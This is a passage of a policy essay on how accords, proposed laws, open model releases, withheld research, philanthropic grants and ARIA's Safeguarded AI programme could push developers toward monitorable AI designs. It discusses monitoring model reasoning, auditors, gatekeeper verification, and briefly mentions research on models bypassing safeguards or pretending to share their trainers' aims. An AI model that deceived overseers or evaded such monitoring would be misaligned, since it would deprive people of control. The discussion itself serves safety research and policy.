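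Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards organization without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the plan. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It could set a common limit on depth or a standard way to report it. However, its founders would be judging their own designs, and an agreement among three companies wouldn't stop a fourth from taking their customers with a cheaper latent model.

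The White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, covers more companies. CNA reported that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. These controls are supposed to monitor alignment in critical areas and ensure that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each would aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

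None of these milestones concerns architecture or readable reasoning. An external auditor might still find that it can't assess a model's alignment without reading its reasoning, and ask for access. Whether that puts any pressure on design will depend on what the companies let their auditors examine.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed broader limits on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and pacing the frontier.

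Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under the laws Amodei proposes, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei left the threshold values to a qualified agency. None of these measures restricts a particular design, but an assessment at the start of training would come early enough to question an architecture. If regulators treated poor monitorability as an unacceptable risk, the law would work as an externally enforced commitment to keep models monitorable.

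The steps Anthropic has taken on its own affect its pace. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the wait as time for researchers to examine the new model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors. Neither wait would prevent a company from training a latent reasoner, although the time could help people notice they had one.

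OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* bears more directly on readable reasoning. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI can surpass people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They want the requirements for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. But they want the standards to "accommodate different technical approaches". This is an outcome commitment, so a latent reasoner would be acceptable if its developer could show that people could monitor it some other way.

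OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. This makes some sense because its researchers found that lower perplexity lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. But Jakub Pachocki, who presented the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. A model that became more capable by reasoning longer internally, without writing it out, might therefore stay below the threshold and not be subject to the monitorability requirement meant for such models.

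OpenAI's essay doesn't specify the first threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does describe the problem from the payoff example, saying that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing training in September hurt its competitive position. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would agree on the standards among themselves. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, and he wants the law to require compliance. His approach could supply the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks, if legislators pass such a law and regulators can detect violations.

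## Open releases and withheld research

Agreements and laws work only if developers accept or obey them, but anyone with a trained model can publish it without asking competitors. If enough researchers adopt the model, its design may become the one that most people know how to study. A developer can also keep a model or method secret, hoping that others will take longer to build something similar.

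Most academics study models that someone else trained, so a new open release can quickly change what they work on. But frontier laboratories train their own models and have little reason to copy a published design unless it improves their products.

### How a model becomes the default

A default research model is the one people use unless they have a reason to choose another. A model usually becomes the default after its developer releases the weights, which lets outsiders run, inspect and alter it. Early users write software for it. Later researchers choose it to compare their results with earlier papers, and students learn from tutorials that use it. By then, anyone who switches has to rebuild tools and repeat old experiments.

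BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, became this kind of default. In *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models represent grammar, BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58 per cent. The review attributes this partly to BERT's early availability, though BERT also performed well and suited many research questions. BERT predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, whereas chatbots generate text from left to right. Of the studies reviewed, 59 per cent examined only models of BERT's type and 28 per cent examined only left-to-right models.

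*Pando* (2026) gives more direct evidence that tools affect researchers' choice of model. To test interpretability methods, the researchers trained 720 variants of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. They chose it because experiments on it were quick and existing interpretability tools supported it.

Old models also stay in use because they are cheap to run. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that scientists in every field they examined tended to use models at least three years old. In 2024, the average newly built model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists adopted. A default can therefore last for years after frontier developers have moved on.

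### EleutherAI and Pythia

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper but didn't publish its weights. That July, partly in response, a group of volunteers founded EleutherAI to build an open equivalent. Stella Biderman, who later became its executive director, told the US Senate that the founders thought withholding GPT-3 was stifling research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

In an essay defending this plan, EleutherAI argued that some important safety research requires access to a large model's weights. Its members thought the first AI to transform society might well be a scaled-up transformer. GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, so they thought researchers could study models of its size before more dangerous ones arrived. They also argued that over 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release came from OpenAI publishing the paper, which showed well-funded groups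 that a simple method worked. They said they would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters.

This is a reasonable case for releasing models behind the frontier, but the research may not transfer if dangerous future systems don't resemble present ones. If they do, open models also help people who want to make transformers more capable, which strengthens the dominant design.

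EleutherAI released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in June 2021. According to InfoQ (2021), co-founder Connor Leahy justified the release as a way to enable more safety research, especially by people with few resources. A 20-billion-parameter model followed in 2022.

Its next major release, Pythia, was designed for research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They made two versions of each size, one trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, models of every size were trained on the same data in the same order.

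The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its parameters at different points in training. Eleven cover the start and the first 512 steps, when a model changes quickly. The other 143 are 1,000 steps apart. Each step uses 1,024 passages of text, so the 50-millionth passage appears in step 48,829. Researchers can compare the checkpoints at steps 48,000 and 49,000 to see whether the model memorized the passage between them.

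Checkpoints also let researchers rerun part of training with one thing changed. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7 and 21 per cent of some runs after replacing most masculine pronouns in the data with feminine ones, and this reduced gender bias on the test they were targeting. In another experiment, they found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters started doing better on tasks whose terms were common in the training data only after about 65,000 steps. Finding when this began required checkpoints from during training.

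Other researchers chose Pythia for these features. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used Pythia's checkpoints to follow how circuits develop in models of different sizes. It tested tasks already studied in other models, which gave the researchers clues about what to look for. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs with different random starting points, so researchers could check whether a finding was an accident of one run.

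OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is similarly open about data, code and checkpoints, although its main purpose is open scientific research rather than safety. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 for testing whether a finding holds across models. It observes that most available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they are a poor sample of the models people could build.

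### Releasing tools

A safety-motivated actor can also influence the default by publishing tools for models that other people built. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he was frustrated by the open-source tools available outside large laboratories. The library lets researchers record and alter a model's activations while the model runs. Its documentation lists more than 9,000 supported models, and a popular interpretability course uses exercises written for it.

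TransformerLens has stayed in use through several generations of models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used it to repeat an earlier study of GPT-2 and Pythia, then extended the work to Llama 3.1. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used it on Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is tied much more closely to particular models. It is a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's activations, x, as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

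x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the pattern of activations that represents feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. If only 50 of 16,000 features are active for a token, a researcher has 50 candidate concepts to examine instead of thousands of overlapping signals.

Each dictionary fits one part of one model, so it can't simply be reused on another. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore had to train a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models. This involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, far more than most university groups could manage. By doing this work once, DeepMind gave other researchers a strong reason to study its models.

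Gemma Scope's open release may also have encouraged researchers to stay with sparse autoencoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team behind the tools has given lower priority to fundamental research on such methods. Researchers could keep using the method mainly because good tools for it are available, even if its original promoters have become less interested.

### Which open models researchers use

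Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. The table gives the results for the first half of 2026. Papers that used only one model family probably reveal more about researchers' preferences, since researchers comparing several families often include popular ones by default.

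| Open-weight family | Share of papers using one family | Share of papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| All others | 7.0% | 31.2% |

OpenAI's GPT family, which is mostly closed, was still the most popular, at 44.2 per cent of papers that relied on a single model family. Pythia and OLMo aren't listed separately, but even if they made up the entire "others" category, fewer papers would rely on them alone than on Llama alone.

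Qwen's position is partly due to geography. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used Chinese open models in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers without an observed link to China. The growth of open models in science is therefore not due only to a growing preference for transparency.

Download counts also put Qwen far ahead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942.1 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026 and 476.0 million of Llama models. Of the new models that others adapted from those it tracked, 69 per cent were based on Qwen in February 2026. Six months later, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in half a year, though it may have counted downloads differently.

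EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models in total, while Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February 2026 alone. Automated software inflates these totals by downloading the same files repeatedly, but the difference in scale is still large.

Safety research wasn't the main purpose of Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a partial exception, because OpenAI avoided directly training the model's chain of thought and hoped others would use it to study monitoring. But useful models in convenient sizes have been much more influential overall than models designed for researchers.

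Interpretability researchers probably choose models differently, since they need tools and checkpoints more than top performance. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. Pythia and Gemma are likely to matter more in interpretability than in science generally, but Dunivin's figures don't report the field separately.

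### Whether safety researchers set the default

Biderman and colleagues based Pythia's architecture largely on GPT-3 and wanted it to stay close to common practice, so that findings would apply to other models. They made one choice to help interpretability. Some transformers use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into scores for the next token. Pythia uses separate matrices because earlier work suggested that this made models easier to study.

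EleutherAI has somewhat influenced how large companies build models, but not in a way that made the models easier to align. In an ordinary transformer layer, attention runs first and the multilayer perceptron uses its result. EleutherAI's GPT-J runs them in parallel. Google adopted this in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, mainly because it made training faster. Biderman and colleagues also list Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, among the models trained on EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile.

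The default open model has changed more easily than the architecture. Lambert and Brand describe a shift from early Llama and Mistral models to Llama 3 and then to Qwen within about three years. These families are similar enough that much of the software and expertise carries over, so a research community can switch from Llama to Qwen and keep using transformers.

### The test of an alternative design

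Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, is a better test of whether an open release can draw people to a different architecture. It is a state-space model, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it at each token, instead of using attention over all earlier tokens. Processing long texts therefore takes less computation. This design doesn't obviously make the model easier to interpret, because the summary is itself a list of internal numbers.

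Mamba attracted a large research community and thousands of citations. Companies started combining its layers with attention, as Nvidia did in its Nemotron 3 models. Lambert and Brand found that Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss 120B had exceptionally many downloads compared with other models of similar size.

Interpretability tools have been slower to adapt. TransformerLens can run Mamba models and record some of their activations, but its maintainers label this support experimental. Their main automated checks don't cover state-space models because the checks rely on "transformer-shaped assumptions" about a model's parts. The maintainers plan to revisit this if hybrid models become a priority or a user asks.

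Designs intended to be readable have drawn much smaller communities. Nanda trained and published small models that use Anthropic's softmax linear units. OpenAI published small weight-sparse models, and at least one study has followed up on the approach. Neither design appears to have models, tools and courses comparable to those for ordinary transformers.

Mamba had an advantage because even people with no interest in safety wanted its speed. Readable designs mainly offer insight into models that nobody deploys, and weight-sparse ones require far more computation. Publishing such a design lets people study it, but the design probably needs better performance, lower costs or sustained funding before many people will adopt it.

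### Withholding models and methods

The best-known early attempt to withhold a language model was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In February, OpenAI published a paper describing the model but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

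By then, others had trained copies. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* includes a 2021 interview that covers how Leahy replicated GPT-2 as a student. He planned to publish his copy in 2019 but decided against it after speaking to OpenAI. Two researchers at Brown University released their own full-size replication that August. Persuading one replicator to hold back couldn't keep the model private, because others had the same published instructions.

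Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to accelerate AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which made withholding Claude commercially costly. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If an earlier release of Claude would have started the same commercial rush that ChatGPT did, Anthropic may have delayed that rush by several months. But the chatbots eventually released had much the same design, so withholding Claude affected the pace of AI more than its direction.

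Some organizations restricted publication more broadly. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, decided to keep most new research private by default, including its search for more transparent foundations for AI. In 2020 it reported that this search had largely failed, so the policy was never tested on a successful design. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally avoided publishing research that would advance capabilities. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's architecture or training that year, citing competition as well as safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, mainly to protect its competitive position.

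A policy of withholding research looks the same from outside whether its motive is safety or commercial. Commercial interest may at least make the policy more durable, as long as secrecy remains profitable.

### How long a secret lasts

A few cases give a rough idea of how much time withholding buys:

| What OpenAI withheld | Announced | Comparable work elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full weights | February 2019 | Brown University replication, August 2019 | 6 months |
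| GPT-3's weights | May 2020 | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months |
| Training method of o1, its first reasoning model | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Only the last case, o1, involved a largely undisclosed method, since OpenAI had published papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3. DeepSeek may not have used the same method as OpenAI, but it achieved comparable results and published its own method. The secrecy also arguably began before o1's release. Press reports in November 2023 described Q*, an internal OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. If that work led to o1, OpenAI kept its approach private for at least 14 months. Announcing a success seems to considerably shorten the time a method stays secret, because competitors learn that the problem can be solved.

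Withholding GPT-3's weights delayed academic study more than it delayed well-funded competitors, which is the opposite of what someone concerned about oversight would want. A Chinese company had a model of roughly the same size within a year of the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI's largest model had only 20 billion parameters in early 2022, and Meta first offered researchers the weights of a 175-billion-parameter equivalent that May, two years after the paper.

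Keeping a method secret could still help if the method would make a less alignable design cheap enough to use. A delay of 4 to 14 months would give overseers more time to prepare, provided they knew they needed to. But secrecy at one laboratory helps little once the idea is public. By the time OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in Astra, competitors could already work from a published version, but outside researchers still lacked the details they needed to judge the risk.

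## Grant priorities of philanthropies and safety institutes

An AI design that performs worse than its rivals needs funding until it catches up, if it ever does. Companies have little reason to provide it, so the money usually comes from foundations and public bodies. A grant can let a small group keep working on an unpopular approach and train students. If the group then produces an impressive result, companies and governments may invest far more than the original funder could. The initial grants can be small, but the funder has to pick an approach that works and keep paying until it produces results.

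### Neural networks in Canada

The best historical example of a small grant programme influencing which AI paradigm prevails is that of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which backed neural networks when most AI researchers preferred other methods. CIFAR's motive was scientific rather than safety-related.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had belonged to CIFAR's first AI programme since 1987. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a new one, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton led it for ten years, during which CIFAR gave it about $10 million. Early members included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. In 2005 the programme began a week-long summer school with 28 participants, and more than 2,700 people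 have attended since.

CIFAR funds its programmes for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. It renewed its neural network programme in 2008 (CIFAR, *Learning in Machines & Brains*), before the approach had clearly succeeded. Toronto Life reports that neural networks began to outperform older methods in speech and image recognition around 2009.

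In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, convinced most of the field by winning a contest in which software had to identify the main object in a photograph. The correct label was missing from their network's top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Google bought their start-up the following March. In 2017, The Logic reports, the Canadian government allocated C$125 million to a national AI strategy managed by CIFAR. That was about 12 times what CIFAR had spent on the programme in its first decade. By then Hinton was also working at Google and LeCun at Facebook, according to Computer Graphics World's *Facebook Announces Major AI Commitment to CIFAR*.

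It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. The Walrus' *How We Finally Taught Machines to Think* points out that the central training method, backpropagation, was decades old, and that computers had only recently become fast enough to make it practical. The 2012 network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which other researchers had built, and ran on two graphics cards designed for video games. It did not use a technique that CIFAR programme members had promoted in 2006, in which a deep network first learns one layer at a time from unlabelled data.

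Researchers outside the programme were making similar progress. In Switzerland, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group was training deep networks on graphics cards by 2010 and won several image-recognition contests in 2011. Neural networks would therefore very probably have succeeded without CIFAR, perhaps a few years later. CIFAR's clearest contribution was keeping a group of capable people together until the hardware and data were available, which gave them a large influence on how the field developed.

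Hardware and data were about to favour neural networks no matter who funded them. A safer design may have no such advantage. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, run inefficiently on the chips developers already own.

### What safety funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a publication whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it planned to provide roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months. The announcement, which Narayanan (2025) forwarded to a university mailing list, invited requests for anything from credits to use commercial models to seed money for new research organizations.

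Open Philanthropy's round covered 21 research areas. Most were about existing kinds of language model, with questions such as how to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards, or whether a model can pretend to share its trainers' aims. One area was more transparent architectures. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how much it spent on each area, so the list shows what applicants could propose but not where the money went.

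Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, started a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety in 2025. The foundation often funds the same groups as Coefficient Giving. Both were among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit that received more than $30 million in commitments that year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI mostly studies the weaknesses of current models.

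The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is broader. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out harmful actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. The second question leaves room for new designs. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. By the time it announced its first 60 grants, for which more than 800 teams had applied, the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all the money went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

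Two of the three projects described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* could change how developers build AI. One is LawZero's Scientist AI. The other, at Stanford, tests a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. The third applies economic theory to the rules and incentives around AI systems. The institute chose these examples to show the range of its grants, so they are weak evidence of how it divides its funding overall.

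The Alignment Project may not provide the steady support that CIFAR did. The UK AI Security Institute first said it would open another round of the project in summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. A group developing a new architecture may need funding for much longer than one round provides.

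The US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to Open Philanthropy. The programme's planned budget was $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for the whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and test whether it did. Projects that improved safety only by making a system more accurate at ordinary tasks didn't qualify.

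These rules could have favoured designs that are easier to verify than a large transformer, but most of the 11 projects in the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for reinforcement learning. Only two focused on generative AI. Safety is much easier to define precisely for a car, which can be required to stay a certain distance from pedestrians, than for a chatbot that can discuss anything. The programme is now closed to applications, and no leading developer is known to have changed its main design because of it.

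### The money behind LawZero

LawZero is the clearest case of safety funders paying for a different AI design. It had nearly $30 million when it launched in June 2025, THE Journal reported, and its donors included Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. With 15 researchers at the time, it had about $2 million for each. That funding was enough for several years of salaries but not for training a frontier model.

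In January 2026 the Gates Foundation joined LawZero's backers, which LawZero says brought its total funding to more than $35 million. The size of the grant is undisclosed, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, but the increase in funding since the launch suggests it was about $5 million or less. LawZero presented the work as useful for scientific research and drug discovery as well as safety. That probably helped attract a foundation best known for global health, and a design with several uses has more potential funders.

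Canada and Germany have since promised LawZero $300 million, several times what it had raised from philanthropists. This resembles what happened in Canada after 2012, except that the governments promised the money before Scientist AI had matched any conventional system. Bengio's reputation and growing public concern about AI may have partly substituted for the kind of technical result that won support for neural networks. The early grants still mattered because they gave the governments an organization to fund, but they haven't yet changed what any leading developer builds.

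### Comparing grants with frontier spending

Open Philanthropy's 2025 round, the Alignment Project, the National Science Foundation's awards, FAR.AI's funding and LawZero's funding before its government support total about $150 million. This total counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving supports several of the recipients, and it combines grants that cover different periods. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend more than $150 million on capital projects every two hours, on average, in 2026.

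The comparison understates the importance of grants, because companies spend most of their money on things other than choosing a design. A grant mainly pays researchers, and one good idea can affect how a company uses all its chips. CIFAR's programme cost only about $1 million a year, and larger companies adopted the approach it funded once it worked. The total also omits developers' own spending on safety research, which they don't fully disclose.

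The gap matters most when researchers have to show that a new design works at full size. In 2012 Hinton's group beat the best image-recognition software using two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. If a leading language model now costs $300 million to train, the Alignment Project's largest grant, £1 million (about $1.3 million), would pay for less than 0.5% of that. Researchers with that grant would have to predict how their design performs at more than 200 times the scale they could test, and a benefit can fade at larger scale, as it did with softmax linear units.

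Small tests can attract attention. The Mamba paper reported tests on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the design's speed gave companies a reason to pay for larger tests. A design whose main benefit is safety may need grants for both the small and the larger tests.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

A funder can also try to influence a developer from inside. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal.

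Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading developer to supporting any particular line of research.

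In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from a prominent safety funder. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, one-eighth of what OpenAI received, to an institute looking for different foundations for AI.

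Open Philanthropy also disclosed conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The grant doesn't seem to have given Open Philanthropy a lasting right to a seat, so its influence depended on who the directors were.

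When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. It doesn't appear to have published an answer. The grant's defenders say that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, and that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. Outsiders can't check this claim. The paper that introduced RLHF for deep networks came out three months after the grant, but Christiano and Amodei were already at OpenAI, so the grant can't be credited with starting that work. No public evidence suggests that the board seat affected OpenAI's choice of architecture.

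Critics also argue that the grant accelerated OpenAI's progress by paying for experiments that helped it attract Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. Defenders reply that other donors had pledged up to $1 billion, and that OpenAI would have raised more money sooner without the grant. However, OpenAI later said that it received only about $130 million in donations as a non-profit, so the grant was nearly a quarter of the total. The grant was for general support, so it also helped pay for work on capabilities. OpenAI would probably have survived without it, but it very likely had some effect on the pace of AI.

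### Whether to back designs outside the mainstream

Bengio thinks funders should support new designs because the dangers come from how developers train today's systems. He told Fortune (2026) that his research on an alternative had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". The UK AI Security Institute's more cautious reason for funding varied approaches is that methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones. Companies are unlikely to fund such backup approaches themselves.

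Funders who prefer work on mainstream systems think it is more likely to be used. Open Philanthropy argued for working closely with OpenAI partly on the grounds that leading developers would shape AI's effects on the world, whatever outside researchers did. Work on monitoring or testing a deployed model can also help within months, whereas CIFAR's programme ran for eight years before its decisive result.

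Suppose a $10 million programme has a 2 per cent chance of producing a safer design that leading developers adopt. For the programme to be a better use of money than work on existing models, success has to be worth more than 50 times what that work would reliably achieve with the same $10 million. If there is also an even chance that the design arrives too late to matter, success has to be worth more than 100 times as much. Whether those odds are acceptable depends largely on how long safeguards for current systems will keep working.

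Few funders have to choose one side. Coefficient Giving supports both LawZero and FAR.AI, so in practice the disagreement is about how much to give each side. Small early tests of unusual designs seem worth funding even if most fail, provided funders keep supporting the designs whose advantages hold up as the models grow. CIFAR could finance its programme until neural networks succeeded, but a foundation backing a new AI design today will probably need a government or a large company to pay for the final test.

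## Government research programmes for safer AI designs

Governments can afford larger tests of a new design than most foundations can. A mission-oriented research agency concentrates on a few technical goals, whereas AI safety institutes usually spread their grants across many independent teams. The agency hires a programme director for a few years and gives that person a budget and a goal specific enough to tell whether it has been met. The director picks teams whose work should fit together, pays them in stages, and can cancel any part that no longer looks worthwhile. This approach comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which dates from 1958.

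Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows the same model. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that its founders wanted it free of "red tape". They also question its awards to American firms, some of which had set up British subsidiaries only days or weeks earlier. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in the UK.

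ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to change how people everywhere use frontier AI.

### The gatekeeper design

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple 2024), written by the programme's first director, argued that testing can reveal a danger but gives little assurance that none remains, because users will try things the testers didn't. It called for a mathematical guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition in the place where a system would operate. Frontier models would help produce the guarantee but stay in a secure facility. Customers would receive narrower systems, such as software that balances an electricity grid, once each had passed a "gatekeeper". The plan left pretraining and the transformer unchanged, but changed what developers would build from a frontier model and release.

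*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines the three parts of such a guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that can be written in words as

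P(the AI's actions harm someone whom doing nothing would not have harmed) < 1/10,000

The proof comes as a certificate, meaning a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind that Dalrymple lists, a supermartingale, works roughly like a risk score. It assigns a number V(x) to every state x that the system and its surroundings could be in, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

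- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at least 1 whenever x is unsafe.
- From any state, the average value of V at the next step is no higher than it is now.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the score of the starting state. Suppose that score is 0.0001 and more than one run in 10,000 becomes unsafe. Each unsafe run scores at least 1 and no run scores below 0, so the average score would exceed 0.0001, which the third condition rules out.

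An untrusted AI can search for the certificate, because a small, trusted program checks the result. If a neural network is too complicated to verify in advance, a verifier can check each action before the network takes it. The verifier has to confirm that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the action. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

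The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, even a perfect proof cannot guarantee a risk below about 1 per cent. Dalrymple therefore wanted AI assistants to help write the models and specifications, and people to audit them.

He also theorised that competing companies and governments might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside verified systems if doing so yielded more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI and reduced the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years. Those thresholds are illustrative because they came from a simplified game-theoretic model.

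### Dropping the machine-learning phase

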